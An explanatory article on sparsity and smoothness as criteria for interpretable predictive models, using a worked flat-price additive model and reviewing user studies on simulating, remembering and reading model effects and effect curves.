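# Sparsity and smoothness as criteria for models that people can understand

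## What do sparsity and smoothness mean in a predictive model?

Researchers in statistics and machine learning associate two properties of predictive models, sparsity and smoothness, with being easy to understand. A predictive model is a formula or procedure that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as the sale price of a flat. These facts, such as the flat's floor area and the age of the building, are called features. A model is sparse when it uses a small subset of the available features. It is smooth when the prediction changes gradually as any one feature changes, without jumps or rapid wiggles.

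Both ideas are simplest to state for tabular data, where each case is a row and each feature is a column with a plain meaning. Regulated businesses particularly need readable models of such data. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), who worked in the model risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, use mortgage default as their case study. A bank has to check that the effects in its model agree with what lenders already know, for instance that borrowers with weaker credit scores default more often, and it can't do this without seeing the effects.

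### Additive models and effect curves

The check is easiest when each feature has an effect of its own. An additive model has this form. Its prediction is a constant plus one separate effect per feature:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature and f₁ is its effect curve, the function that shows how that feature changes the prediction. (Many papers call it a shape function.) Take a model for the price of a flat, in thousands:

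price = 300 + 4 × (area − 60) + age effect

The age effect falls by 3 a year for 20 years and then stays at −60. A ten-year-old flat of 75 m² therefore costs 300 + 60 − 30 = 330. The constant, 300, is the price of a new flat of 60 m², but that starting point is a convention. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, centre every curve so that its average effect is zero. Doing the same here would change the constant and shift the curves up or down without changing any price.

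Sometimes the sum cannot serve directly as the prediction. A probability, for example, has to lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can be 7. A generalized additive model (GAM) therefore uses a fixed link function to convert between the sum and the expected outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual link is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In a model that estimates the chance that a flat sells within a month, a sum of 0 then means 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. The same step of 1 on an effect curve raises the probability by 23 percentage points at the start of that range and by 7 at the end. The effects still add up, but on the log-odds scale, which few lay readers think in. Hastie and Tibshirani used this link to relate the five-year survival of 306 breast cancer patients to age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes.

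An additive model leaves out interactions, which are joint effects of two or more features that separate curves cannot reproduce. If an extra square metre adds 5 in a new building but only 3 in an old one, no single curve can show the effect of area. A heat map can show a joint effect of two features, as Sudjianto and Zhang note, but a joint effect of three or more has too many dimensions to show this way. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, argue that leaving out interactions makes a model intelligible because a user can see what each feature contributes, however complicated that contribution may be. They rank linear models highest for intelligibility, additive models next and unrestricted models last, with the reverse order for accuracy. They measured accuracy, but the intelligibility ranking is their own judgement.

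### A harder version of the same model

A model can meet Lou and colleagues' standard and still be tedious to read. For example, the model in the flat example could keep its area effect but have a ripple added to its age curve, so that the curve swings up to 6 above and below the old line once every five years. It could also gain ten weak features, such as the storey, the ceiling height, the month of listing and the distance to a bus stop, each with its own curve that moves the price by at most 2 either way.

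| Age of flat | Plain age effect | Age effect with ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | −27 | −32.7 |
| 10 years | −30 | −30.0 |
| 11 years | −33 | −27.3 |
| 12 years | −36 | −32.5 |
| 13 years | −39 | −42.5 |

With the ripple, the ten-year-old flat still gets −30 for its age, but the effect of another year changes. In the plain model, another year lowers the price of any flat under 20 years old by 3. With the ripple, it adds almost 3 for a ten-year-old flat but subtracts about 5 for an eleven-year-old and about 10 for a twelve-year-old. Working out a flat's age from its price is harder still. In the plain model, a 75 m² flat is priced at 330 at only one age. With the ripple, and with the weak features set aside, it has that price at roughly 8.3, 10 and 11.7 years.

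The ten weak features also make the prediction harder to work out, because the reader now has to look up twelve effects and add them to the constant. Skipping the weak ones would change the prediction by at most 20, and usually by much less, since some raise the price while others lower it. But the reader would have to look at all ten curves first to know that they are weak. A reader can write down the plain model from memory by remembering five numbers (300, 60, 4, 3 and 20), but hardly anyone could remember the larger model.

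The effect of area is no harder to understand than before. An extra square metre still adds 4 to the prediction, whatever the age or the storey. This follows from additivity alone, so it would still be true if the additive model had fifty more features.

Sudjianto and Zhang say that a readable model should have as few features as possible, with effects as smooth as possible, and they list both criteria in a template for rating models. The smoothness requirement is much older: Hastie and Tibshirani defined their models as sums of smooth functions in 1986, and Wood (2024) keeps that definition in the review *Generalized Additive Models*. Splines, which are curves joined from polynomial pieces, are now a common way to fit such functions, but Hastie and Tibshirani fitted short straight lines to neighbouring data points and mentioned cubic splines only as an alternative.

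Their main reason for adding up one-feature curves was statistical. With many features at once, the nearest comparable cases are too far away for local averaging to work. Easier interpretation was a further advantage. But they did favour smoothness, choosing a smoother curve than the best-scoring one whenever it raised the estimated prediction error by less than 1%.

### Few features, few weights, few rules

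"Sparse" often means something broader than "few features". In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe sparsity as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters, which are the numbers learned in training. In a linear model each feature has one weight, so setting a weight to zero removes a feature, and the number of non-zero weights equals the number of features. When a feature's effect can be a curve, the number of parameters and the number of features can differ. The rippled age curve, for example, may need a dozen parameters even though it uses only one feature.

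Sparsity can make a neural network easier to read without reducing its number of features. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a network trained on data with two features. Networks of this type behave like a set of linear formulas, one for each region of the data. A sparsity constraint on the weights reduced the number of formulas to a little over ten, and the network still had two features.

Rule-based models need another measure of sparsity, the size of the rule set. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, by changing the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output. A rule set can be large even when it uses few features. For example, one that prices flats by five bands of area and four bands of age uses only two features but has twenty lines, one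 for each combination.

A short explanation of a model is also different from a sparse model. Many tools give the user a brief summary of a complicated model. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) uses house prices to show why this is difficult. One short formula for all houses is easy to remember but too crude to match the model closely. A separate short formula for each house matches better, but a user would have to learn too many formulas. If the model itself is sparse and additive, the user can read all of it and doesn't need a summary.

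Whether a set of features counts as "a small subset" depends on how many were available. Murdoch and colleagues mention genomic datasets with thousands or even millions of features. A model that keeps 200 genes out of 20,000 is very sparse by a statistician's standard, but no person could hold it in mind.

### Smooth, continuous, monotone, linear

Smoothness is easy to confuse with its neighbours. A curve is continuous if it has no jumps, monotone if it never reverses direction, and linear if it is a straight line. The age effect of a flat could combine these in several ways:

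| Age effect | Continuous | Smooth | Monotone | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3 a year for ever | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls fast at first, then levels off gradually | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Falls gently to 50 years, then rises gently as the building gains period charm | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drops by 15 every fifth year and is flat in between | no | no | yes | no |
| Falls by 3 a year, then is flat from year 20 | yes | apart from one corner | yes | no |
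| Has the five-year ripple | yes | not to a reader | no | no |

In the last two rows, the mathematical definition of smoothness does not match how easy the curves are to read. The plain flat model has a corner at 20 years, where the slope switches from −3 to 0, so it is not smooth under a definition that requires a slope at every point. Someone reading the graph sees a single bend. The ripple is a sine wave, which meets that definition but is harder to read. For readability, then, smoothness is a matter of degree and depends on how sharply and how often a curve bends. Many fitting methods apply the same idea by adding a curvature penalty during training. People's own reports also support this view. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) found that the number of kinks in a curve was a better guide to how demanding people judged it to be than the number of visual chunks,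 an older measure based on reversals of trend.

Sudjianto and Zhang list linearity, smoothness and monotonicity separately, which makes sense because a curve can rise in steps and still be monotonic. Monotonicity is mostly about whether a curve agrees with expert knowledge. Additive models don't have to be smooth either. Lou and colleagues built many of their effect curves from small decision trees, which produce steps.

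### What counts as understanding

So far, "easier to understand" has meant several things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, only what people manage to do with a model.

One such ability is simulation, which means estimating what the model will predict for a given case, such as 330 for the ten-year-old flat of 75 m². Another is answering a counterfactual question about how the prediction would change if one feature changed. For example, five more square metres would add 20. A person may also remember the model well enough to do either without looking at it. A person may also notice the model's errors, for example that 330 is far too much for a flat above a nightclub. This differs from what Lage and colleagues call verification, which is checking that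 a given answer follows from the model, because a reader can confirm that 330 is the correct sum without noticing that the price is too high for that flat.

People who can simulate a model are not always better at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that predicted New York apartment prices. People simulated a model best when it had two features and they could see its weights. Yet in most of the experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments.

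People can also be worse at simulating a model from memory than with it in view. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the output of a neural network using either a small decision tree or a set of linear weights. With the tree in view, participants were right 78.7% of the time on a mushroom dataset and 74.8% on a wine dataset. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time on both. Accuracy with the weights showed no significant gap between the two conditions, which the researchers take as a sign that people absorb weights more easily. On the mushroom dataset, however, accuracy had little room to fall, because participants scored only 65.6% with the weights in view and guessing would give 50%.

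Participants in the same study did worse on counterfactual questions, which asked them to change one feature of a wine so that the network's answer flipped. They succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. This may be partly because the explanations only approximated the network and could be wrong about exactly where its answer would flip.

People also use models for different tasks. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast a rejected loan applicant, who may want only the few factors worth changing, with a compliance officer, who needs every factor in case one is illegal. They tested explanations with simulated users first, then with real ones. People needed explanations that were faithful to the model to predict its output or catch a forbidden feature. For "what if"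 questions, robustness mattered more, which roughly means that similar cases get similar explanations. A smooth effect curve offers something close to that, since the effect of age is nearly the same for a ten-year-old flat as for an eleven-year-old one. The value of sparsity depended on how much mental effort the user had to spend.

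## Are models with fewer features easier to understand?

The effort that extra features take is usually explained by the small capacity of working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put that capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four, when people cannot rehearse or group the items. A group that a person already knows counts as one item. The nine letters CIAFBINSA, an example from Lage and colleagues, count as only three items for someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

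Designers of sparse models often cite this limit. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2014) gives Miller's figure as its reason for keeping the number of terms small. Its method produces scoring systems, which are models whose predictions a person can calculate by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few numbers. CHADS₂, an older scoring system that doctors use to judge the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, has five risk factors, each worth 1 or 2 points.

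The argument for fewer features is that people can keep only four to seven things in mind, and to simulate a model they have to keep the effects of all its features in mind. On this argument, nobody can simulate a model with many more features than that.

The first premise is wrong for a reader who has the model on paper. With the twelve-feature model of flat prices, the reader can add the effect of area, write down the total and forget about area before turning to age. Each step involves only two numbers, the running total and the next effect, however many features there are. But each extra feature still takes time and gives the reader another chance to make a mistake. A reader who gets each step right 98% of the time will calculate the price correctly 96% of the time with two features and 78% with twelve.

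Memory matters more when the reader has nothing to write on, wants a rough answer at a glance, or wants to compare all the effects at once. If so, a larger model should mainly slow people down when they work through it step by step, but make them less accurate when they estimate by eye or work from memory.

### Working through a model step by step

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried throughout. Each participant used worksheet-like forms to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two, three or five features. The form for the logistic regression, an additive model with straight-line effects and the log-odds link, listed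 every feature beside its weight, with blanks for the products and the total. Participants then saw the same case with one feature slightly changed and had to give the new answer, without blanks for a second calculation.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

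Guessing would give 50% on either question, and the 54% for the neural network was statistically no better than that.

Slack and colleagues measured a model's size by counting the operations a computer performs to run it on a given case. People took longer as the count rose, and some needed more than half an hour to simulate a neural network. The abstract says that people's accuracy fell as models grew, but the results show a clear decline only for decision trees. Accuracy on logistic regression showed no clear trend as the number of features went from two to five. That range is narrow, as the researchers point out, and some participants may not have understood the arithmetic at all, which would hide a modest effect of size.

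Counting operations also picks up differences that counting features misses. One example tree from Slack and colleagues has only two features, but it reaches one answer at a depth of 5, after 17 operations, and another at a depth of 10, after 32.

Lage and colleagues similarly found that larger rule sets slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed results from the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each rule set had between two and ten lines. Each additional line added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each additional term in the lines' outputs added about two seconds. Lage and colleagues describe these effects as significant only for the food rules,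 but their table shows stronger evidence for the medical ones. Repeating the same condition in more lines didn't significantly affect time, and none of the changes in size or structure significantly affected accuracy.

This doesn't prove that long rule sets are harmless. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made any difficulty show up in response times rather than in accuracy. Their screening also removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

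Adding a concept slowed people much more than adding a line. A rule set might, for instance, define "bad weather" as "rain or wind" and use that name in later lines. Each additional concept, named or not, added about six seconds. People also took longer when the concepts had names than when the conditions were written out in full, by 8 seconds with the food rules and 13 with the medical ones. One might expect the opposite from Miller's idea of grouping. The researchers suspect that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Another possible reason is that a group saves effort only once the reader knows it well, as most people know the CIA.

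The same problem could arise in an additive model. A designer could combine the ten weak features of the flat model into one "amenity score". The model would then have three features instead of twelve, but a reader would have to learn what the score means before using it.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of the number of features more directly, in experiments on New York apartment prices. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw a model with its weights, which had two features for 248 people and eight for 247. Two other groups used the same models with the weights hidden, 247 people with the two-feature model and 256 with the eight-feature model. The remaining 252 people had no model.

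Participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. When rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' predictions were the same for every apartment in the study except one of the unusual ones. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

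After practicing on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the sale price themselves. On the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, the group that saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed the model's predictions best (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

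The group that saw all eight weights guessed the model's predictions less accurately than the other groups did (t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001), including the people who saw no weights. Their own estimates of the sale prices were also further from the model's predictions (t(994) = 2.37, p = 0.018) and from the real prices (t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007). The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment.

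Memory alone can't explain this result, because the weights were on the screen and eight multiplications would have given the exact answer. Most participants probably estimated by eye, since they had no form like Slack and colleagues' to lead them through each step. The number of features may not be the only reason either. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to offset its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have confused people.

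Being able to simulate the model did not make people more willing to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people's own estimates were about as far from the predictions of the visible two-feature model as from those of the hidden eight-feature one (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate on average than they were. All four groups with a model still made better estimates for these apartments than the group without one.

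Two of the twelve apartments were unusual. The researchers invented the stranger one, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The number of features, two or eight, had no significant effect on the correction (F(1,994) = 1.13, p = 0.29). For the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction.

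Three further experiments tried to find out why visible weights made the large error harder to correct:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did visible weights make the error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
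| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had already written down a price that was far too high, which may have raised their final estimate. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead, and the harm from visible weights disappeared.

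The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. Without a warning, people who saw the weights still stayed closer to the wrong price (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001), so earlier guesses can't fully explain the effect. When people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference disappeared (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible weights overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. If two weights are enough to distract people, making a model sparser will not solve the problem, and a warning about unusual cases is more promising.

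Visible weights helped the researchers themselves, who could see that the model added too much to the price for each bathroom and used this to design the unusual apartments. Someone who studies a sparse model before anyone uses it may therefore find errors that a person pricing one apartment after another will miss.

The third experiment also tested whether people rely more on a simple model when they have already made their own estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the way. This share did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205).

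These results come from laypeople doing one prediction task, and real estate agents might behave differently. The two-feature model was also at a disadvantage because participants could see six facts that it ignored and may have thought it too crude to follow.

### Using a model from memory

A small pilot for the third experiment suggests that people can remember and apply a two-feature model. In the pilot, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to its prediction than other participants did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights and were applying them to the new apartment.

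The clearest recent evidence on memory comes from *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 186 people, nearly all without military experience, played a soldier at a checkpoint and classified approaching vehicles as civilian or hostile. Participants studied a model for three minutes, then applied it to videos in which a vehicle arrived within about 17 to 28 seconds. They continued until they had classified each of the eight possible combinations of signs correctly five times in a row.

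All three models in the experiment used the same three features and gave the same answers. The sparse tree first checks whether the vehicle has more than one occupant and, if so, classifies it as civilian without further checks. It classifies a lone driver who does not slow down as hostile, and checks for other signs of a threat only if a lone driver does slow down. The complete tree always checks all three features and has eight endpoints, and the risk table lists the same eight combinations in rows. About 12 to 15 minutes after the learning phase, participants had to reproduce their model in a surprise test.

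| | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed to learn (minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Mean error rate while applying the model | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Mean score in the memory test | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| Participants with a perfect memory score | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The sparse tree did best on every measure. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but most of the pairwise differences in the results are small to medium. The difference in recall between the sparse tree and the risk table was among the largest. Memory scores varied with participants' skill with numbers for the complete tree and the table, but not for the sparse tree.

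This fits the idea that size matters most when people have to work from memory, but every model used the same three features, so the advantage came from having fewer questions and outcomes to remember. Some participants even shortened the longer models. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported using their own rule, which was to shoot if the driver is alone and at least one other sign points to a threat. Only one user of the sparse tree did so. The load on memory may therefore depend more on the shortest version of a model that a reader can find than on the model's length on the page.

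### When people prefer the longer explanation

So far, fewer steps have saved time or helped recall, but people do not always find a shorter explanation more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

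To test plausibility, they collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule of similar generality. In one pair, for example, the shorter rule classifies a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, while the longer rule lists broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. People tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and for the quality of living in cities. The rank correlations between length and preference were 0.37 and 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Length and preference were not significantly related for traffic accidents or film ratings, and people did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains.

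Part of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of cases it covers, but in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" is a larger group than friends alone. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had shown they understood the logical meaning. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). The quiz on "and" also excluded many more people, 44% against 13% for the mushroom rules, so the second group was more highly selected.

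Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues review an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students found larger models more understandable for data about employment, which they probably knew something about, but preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses. In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every feature, sorted into evidence for and against. This format is similar to an additive model that isn't sparse.

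None of this shows that people understand longer models better, because the participants said which model they preferred without having to use it. But whether people accept a model matters in practice. A doctor may refuse to use a model that leaves out a symptom they consider important, and sometimes the doctor will be right, since a feature that hardly changes average accuracy can matter a great deal for a small group. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) calls optimising for simplicity "helpful but incomplete" and notes that practitioners sometimes choose deeper decision trees because they can justify them more convincingly.

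Ustun and colleagues built their method around sparsity, but they describe it as only one aspect of interpretability. They add that weights should be numbers people can easily compare, such as small integers, and that the signs of the weights should agree with what experts know. A short model can still badly contradict expert knowledge. They borrow an example from Rüping, who points out that the statement "rhinoceroses can fly" is easy to understand but nobody would believe it.

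A less absurd case is the formula that Bersimas and colleagues use to predict a child's age from height and weight, with all three on standardised scales:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The formula has only two features, and anyone with a calculator can simulate it. Yet it seems to imply that heavier children are younger, although weight rises with age in the same data. The minus sign makes sense only for children of the same height, among whom the heavier ones tend to be younger. Height and weight are so closely correlated (0.9) that the formula has too large a coefficient for height and a negative one for weight that offsets part of it. With height alone, the best coefficient would be about 1.27. That model is easier to believe, but its mean squared error is 0.42 instead of 0.25. Ustun and colleagues' method makes it possible to forbid a negative coefficient for weight, but this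 would lead to the same one-feature model, because the best permitted coefficient for weight would be zero.

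## Are smooth effect curves easier to read?

A count of features doesn't measure how hard each effect is to read. In the flat model, area and age each count as one feature. A reader can describe the area effect in a few words (4 more for every square metre), but needs a graph and some time to understand the rippled age effect. People usually see effect curves as line graphs, so much of the relevant evidence comes from psychologists who study how people read such graphs.

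### How people divide a line into pieces

A line joins separate points into one object, so people read a line graph by its slope and are generally better at spotting trends in it than in a bar graph, according to research reviewed in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* (Peebles and Ali, 2015). Bars draw attention to heights, which helps with comparing particular amounts. Readers of an effect curve usually want to know how the prediction changes as the feature increases, so a line suits it.

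A trend is harder to see when the line changes direction. Carswell, Emery and Lo (1993), in *Stimulus complexity and information integration in the spontaneous interpretations of line graphs*, showed people single-line graphs, let them study each for as long as they liked, and then asked them to write down what it showed. The graphs differed in symmetry, number of data points, how far they departed from a straight line, and how often the trend reversed. Across two experiments, the number of reversals affected study time the most. More reversals also led people to write more about local details, while straight or symmetrical lines led them to write more about the overall pattern.

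Extra data points had the same effect as straightness, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that readers who can't hold so many points in working memory stop reading them one by one and look at the whole line.

Carswell and colleagues varied bends and reversals separately, so their result helps show which makes a curve hard to read. A line can bend a lot and still keep rising or keep falling, and such bends affected study time less than reversals did.

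Many researchers call the stretch between two reversals a visual chunk and treat it as one unit of reading effort. The plain age curve never reverses, while the rippled one reverses eight times in the first 20 years, which gives nine chunks. But counting chunks can exaggerate the difficulty, because someone who notices that the ripple repeats every five years can remember it as "a wave on a slope", much as people remember the letters C, I and A as the CIA. An irregular curve with eight reversals can't be summarized this way.

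The term "visual chunk" has other meanings too. Peebles and Ali, who work with two-line graphs, count each whole line as a chunk. In bar graphs, a chunk is usually a cluster of bars. In *Graph Structure Supports Graph Description*, Katz, Xi and colleagues asked 39 students to describe bar graphs aloud. Each data set came in two layouts, one with two or three clusters and one with four to six. Before speaking, students looked at the graphs with fewer clusters for 5.5 seconds on average and at the others for 6.8 seconds. Trained raters also gave slightly higher marks to descriptions of the graphs with fewer clusters (47.7 against 46.1 on a scale from 20 to 60).

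The data were the same in both layouts, so the difference came from how the graph grouped them. The result for time is weaker than the paper reports, because its test statistic, F(1,37) = 4.0, gives a p-value just above 0.05, not 0.034. The result for marks is stronger (p = 0.007). Both results are for bars, so they support the general idea of chunks but don't test it on curves.

### What people expect a relation to look like

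Psychologists have also studied how people learn a relation between two quantities without seeing a graph of it. In a typical function-learning experiment, a person sees one value, guesses the value that goes with it, and then sees the right answer. People learn straight-line relations most accurately this way, as Gelpi, Saxena and colleagues (2023) note in *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning*.

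People strongly expect a straight line, as a laboratory version of the game of telephone shows. In chains of nine, 288 psychology students saw bars of different widths and moved a slider to predict the height of a second bar. After 50 rounds with feedback, each student took a test without feedback, and the answers became the training examples for the next student. The first student in each chain learned one of four relations: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of numbers. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line and three with a falling one. Each student distorted the relation a little, mostly toward the line that students expected, and these distortions added up along the chain.

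This matters for people who learn a model from its predictions, one case at a time, or who have to recall an effect curve without the graph. They will probably remember the curve as straighter than it is. It matters much less for people who can see the whole curve. People who see all the data at once, usually as a scatter plot, can pick out complicated non-linear trends and extend them.

Expecting straight lines is also not the same as expecting smoothness. The U-shaped curve in the telephone experiment was smooth, but at least seven of the eight chains that began with it ended with a rising line. It isn't clear that people always favour simple curves. *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions* (Little and Shiffrin, 2009) found that people preferred simple functions when they judged what lay behind noisy data. But in other curve-fitting experiments, people chose curves more complicated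 than the data justified.

*Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* provides some direct evidence on smoothness. People judged how predictable various functions were, and a function's smoothness could affect their judgements more than the amount of random noise or the number of examples. This makes sense because a few known values of a smooth function reveal a lot about the values in between. Someone who knows that the plain age effect is −27 at 9 years and −36 at 12 can correctly guess −33 at 11. With the ripple, the effects at 9 and 12 are −32.7 and −32.5, so the natural guess for 11 is about −32.6, but the true value is −27.3. However, a reader who can see the whole graph doesn't need to guess.

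### Rating the effort of 144 curves

The closest test of effect curves themselves is in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, presented at a conference in January 2025. The researchers fitted three types of additive model to 20 real datasets: one used splines, one used trees, and one combined boosting with neural networks. This produced 1,120 plots, ranging from smooth curves to steps. The researchers selected 144 that covered a wide range of complexity. They put all the plots on standard axes and removed anything that showed what the feature was.

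The researchers recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a line-graph test correctly. After some practice reading values from plots, participants rated the mental effort each plot took from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). Each person rated 32 plots, so each plot received at least 12 ratings, which the researchers averaged. Participants also ranked plots by effort and chose the more demanding plot in eight pairs.

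The researchers then compared the average ratings with five measures that a computer can calculate from the curve:

- **Graph length** is the distance along the curve from one end to the other.
- **Polynomial degree** is the lowest degree of polynomial that fits the curve closely. A straight line has degree 1.
- **Visual chunks** are the stretches between reversals.
- **Turning points** are the local maxima and minima, which the paper calls kinks.
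- **Average kink distance** is the mean distance between turning points, inverted so that a higher value means a busier curve.

For each measure, they fitted a straight line that predicts the average rating from the measure. They then repeated this with the logarithm of one plus the measure, because the first version underestimated the effort required by plots in the middle of the range. The table shows the share of variance in average ratings that each version explained.

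| Measure | Before the logarithm | After the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Graph length | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Polynomial degree | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| Visual chunks | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| Turning points | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Average kink distance | 48.4% | 69.5% |

Turning points did best both times, but after the logarithm their lead over visual chunks was less than one percentage point. The small gap is unsurprising because, by the paper's definitions, a curve with four reversals has four turning points and five chunks, so the two counts should carry the same information. They can't be exactly equivalent in the researchers' software, though, because turning points tied on 9.0% of pairs and chunks on 5.7%. The paper argues that its result challenges the focus on visual chunks in earlier research, but the fits after the logarithm give little support to that claim. It may be better to treat the two measures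 as versions of the same idea.

The researchers propose this formula for the effort that a curve takes:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A curve with four turning points, for example, gets 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(5) = 3.94.

| Turning points | Predicted effort | Increase from one more turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.56 |
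| 4 | 3.94 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4.40 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 7.14 | 0.03 |

Each further turning point adds less than the one before. The first reversal gives a one-way curve a peak or a valley, but a reader probably doesn't follow fifty reversals one by one. The formula can't hold beyond about 200 turning points, where it exceeds 9, the top of the scale.

The values for 4, 6 and 50 come from an example in the paper, where three models' plots of the same feature have those numbers of turning points. The researchers suggest choosing the more accurate of the first two models, because their plots take similar effort to read, and they think the third may be too complex to work with. This is sensible, because the values for 4 and 6 turning points differ by 0.46 and the formula is off by 0.48 on average, so it can't reliably tell such curves apart.

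The rankings and pairs show less clearly which measure is best. The formula's predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.755 with people's own rankings, close to the 0.760 for the average ratings. The average correlation for visual chunks was 0.677. In the pairs, graph length agreed with people's choices most often, 78.3% of the time against 75.4% for turning points. But turning points sometimes produced ties, which graph length never did. If a coin toss settled those ties, turning points would be right about 80% of the time, slightly ahead of graph length.

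The 86.4% is less impressive than it sounds because it refers to average ratings, and individual ratings vary more than averages do. The researchers also chose plots ranging from very simple to very jagged, which makes it easier for any reasonable measure to explain the ratings. The percentage would probably be much lower for a set of curves that all had between two and six turning points.

The practice tasks may also have drawn attention to turning points. In one type of question, people were given an input and had to find the furthest other input that would lead to a certain output. On a curve with reversals, several inputs can lead to the same output, as several ages led to the same price with the ripple, so a reader has to search for them all. People who had just struggled with such questions had good reason to rate curves with many reversals as demanding.

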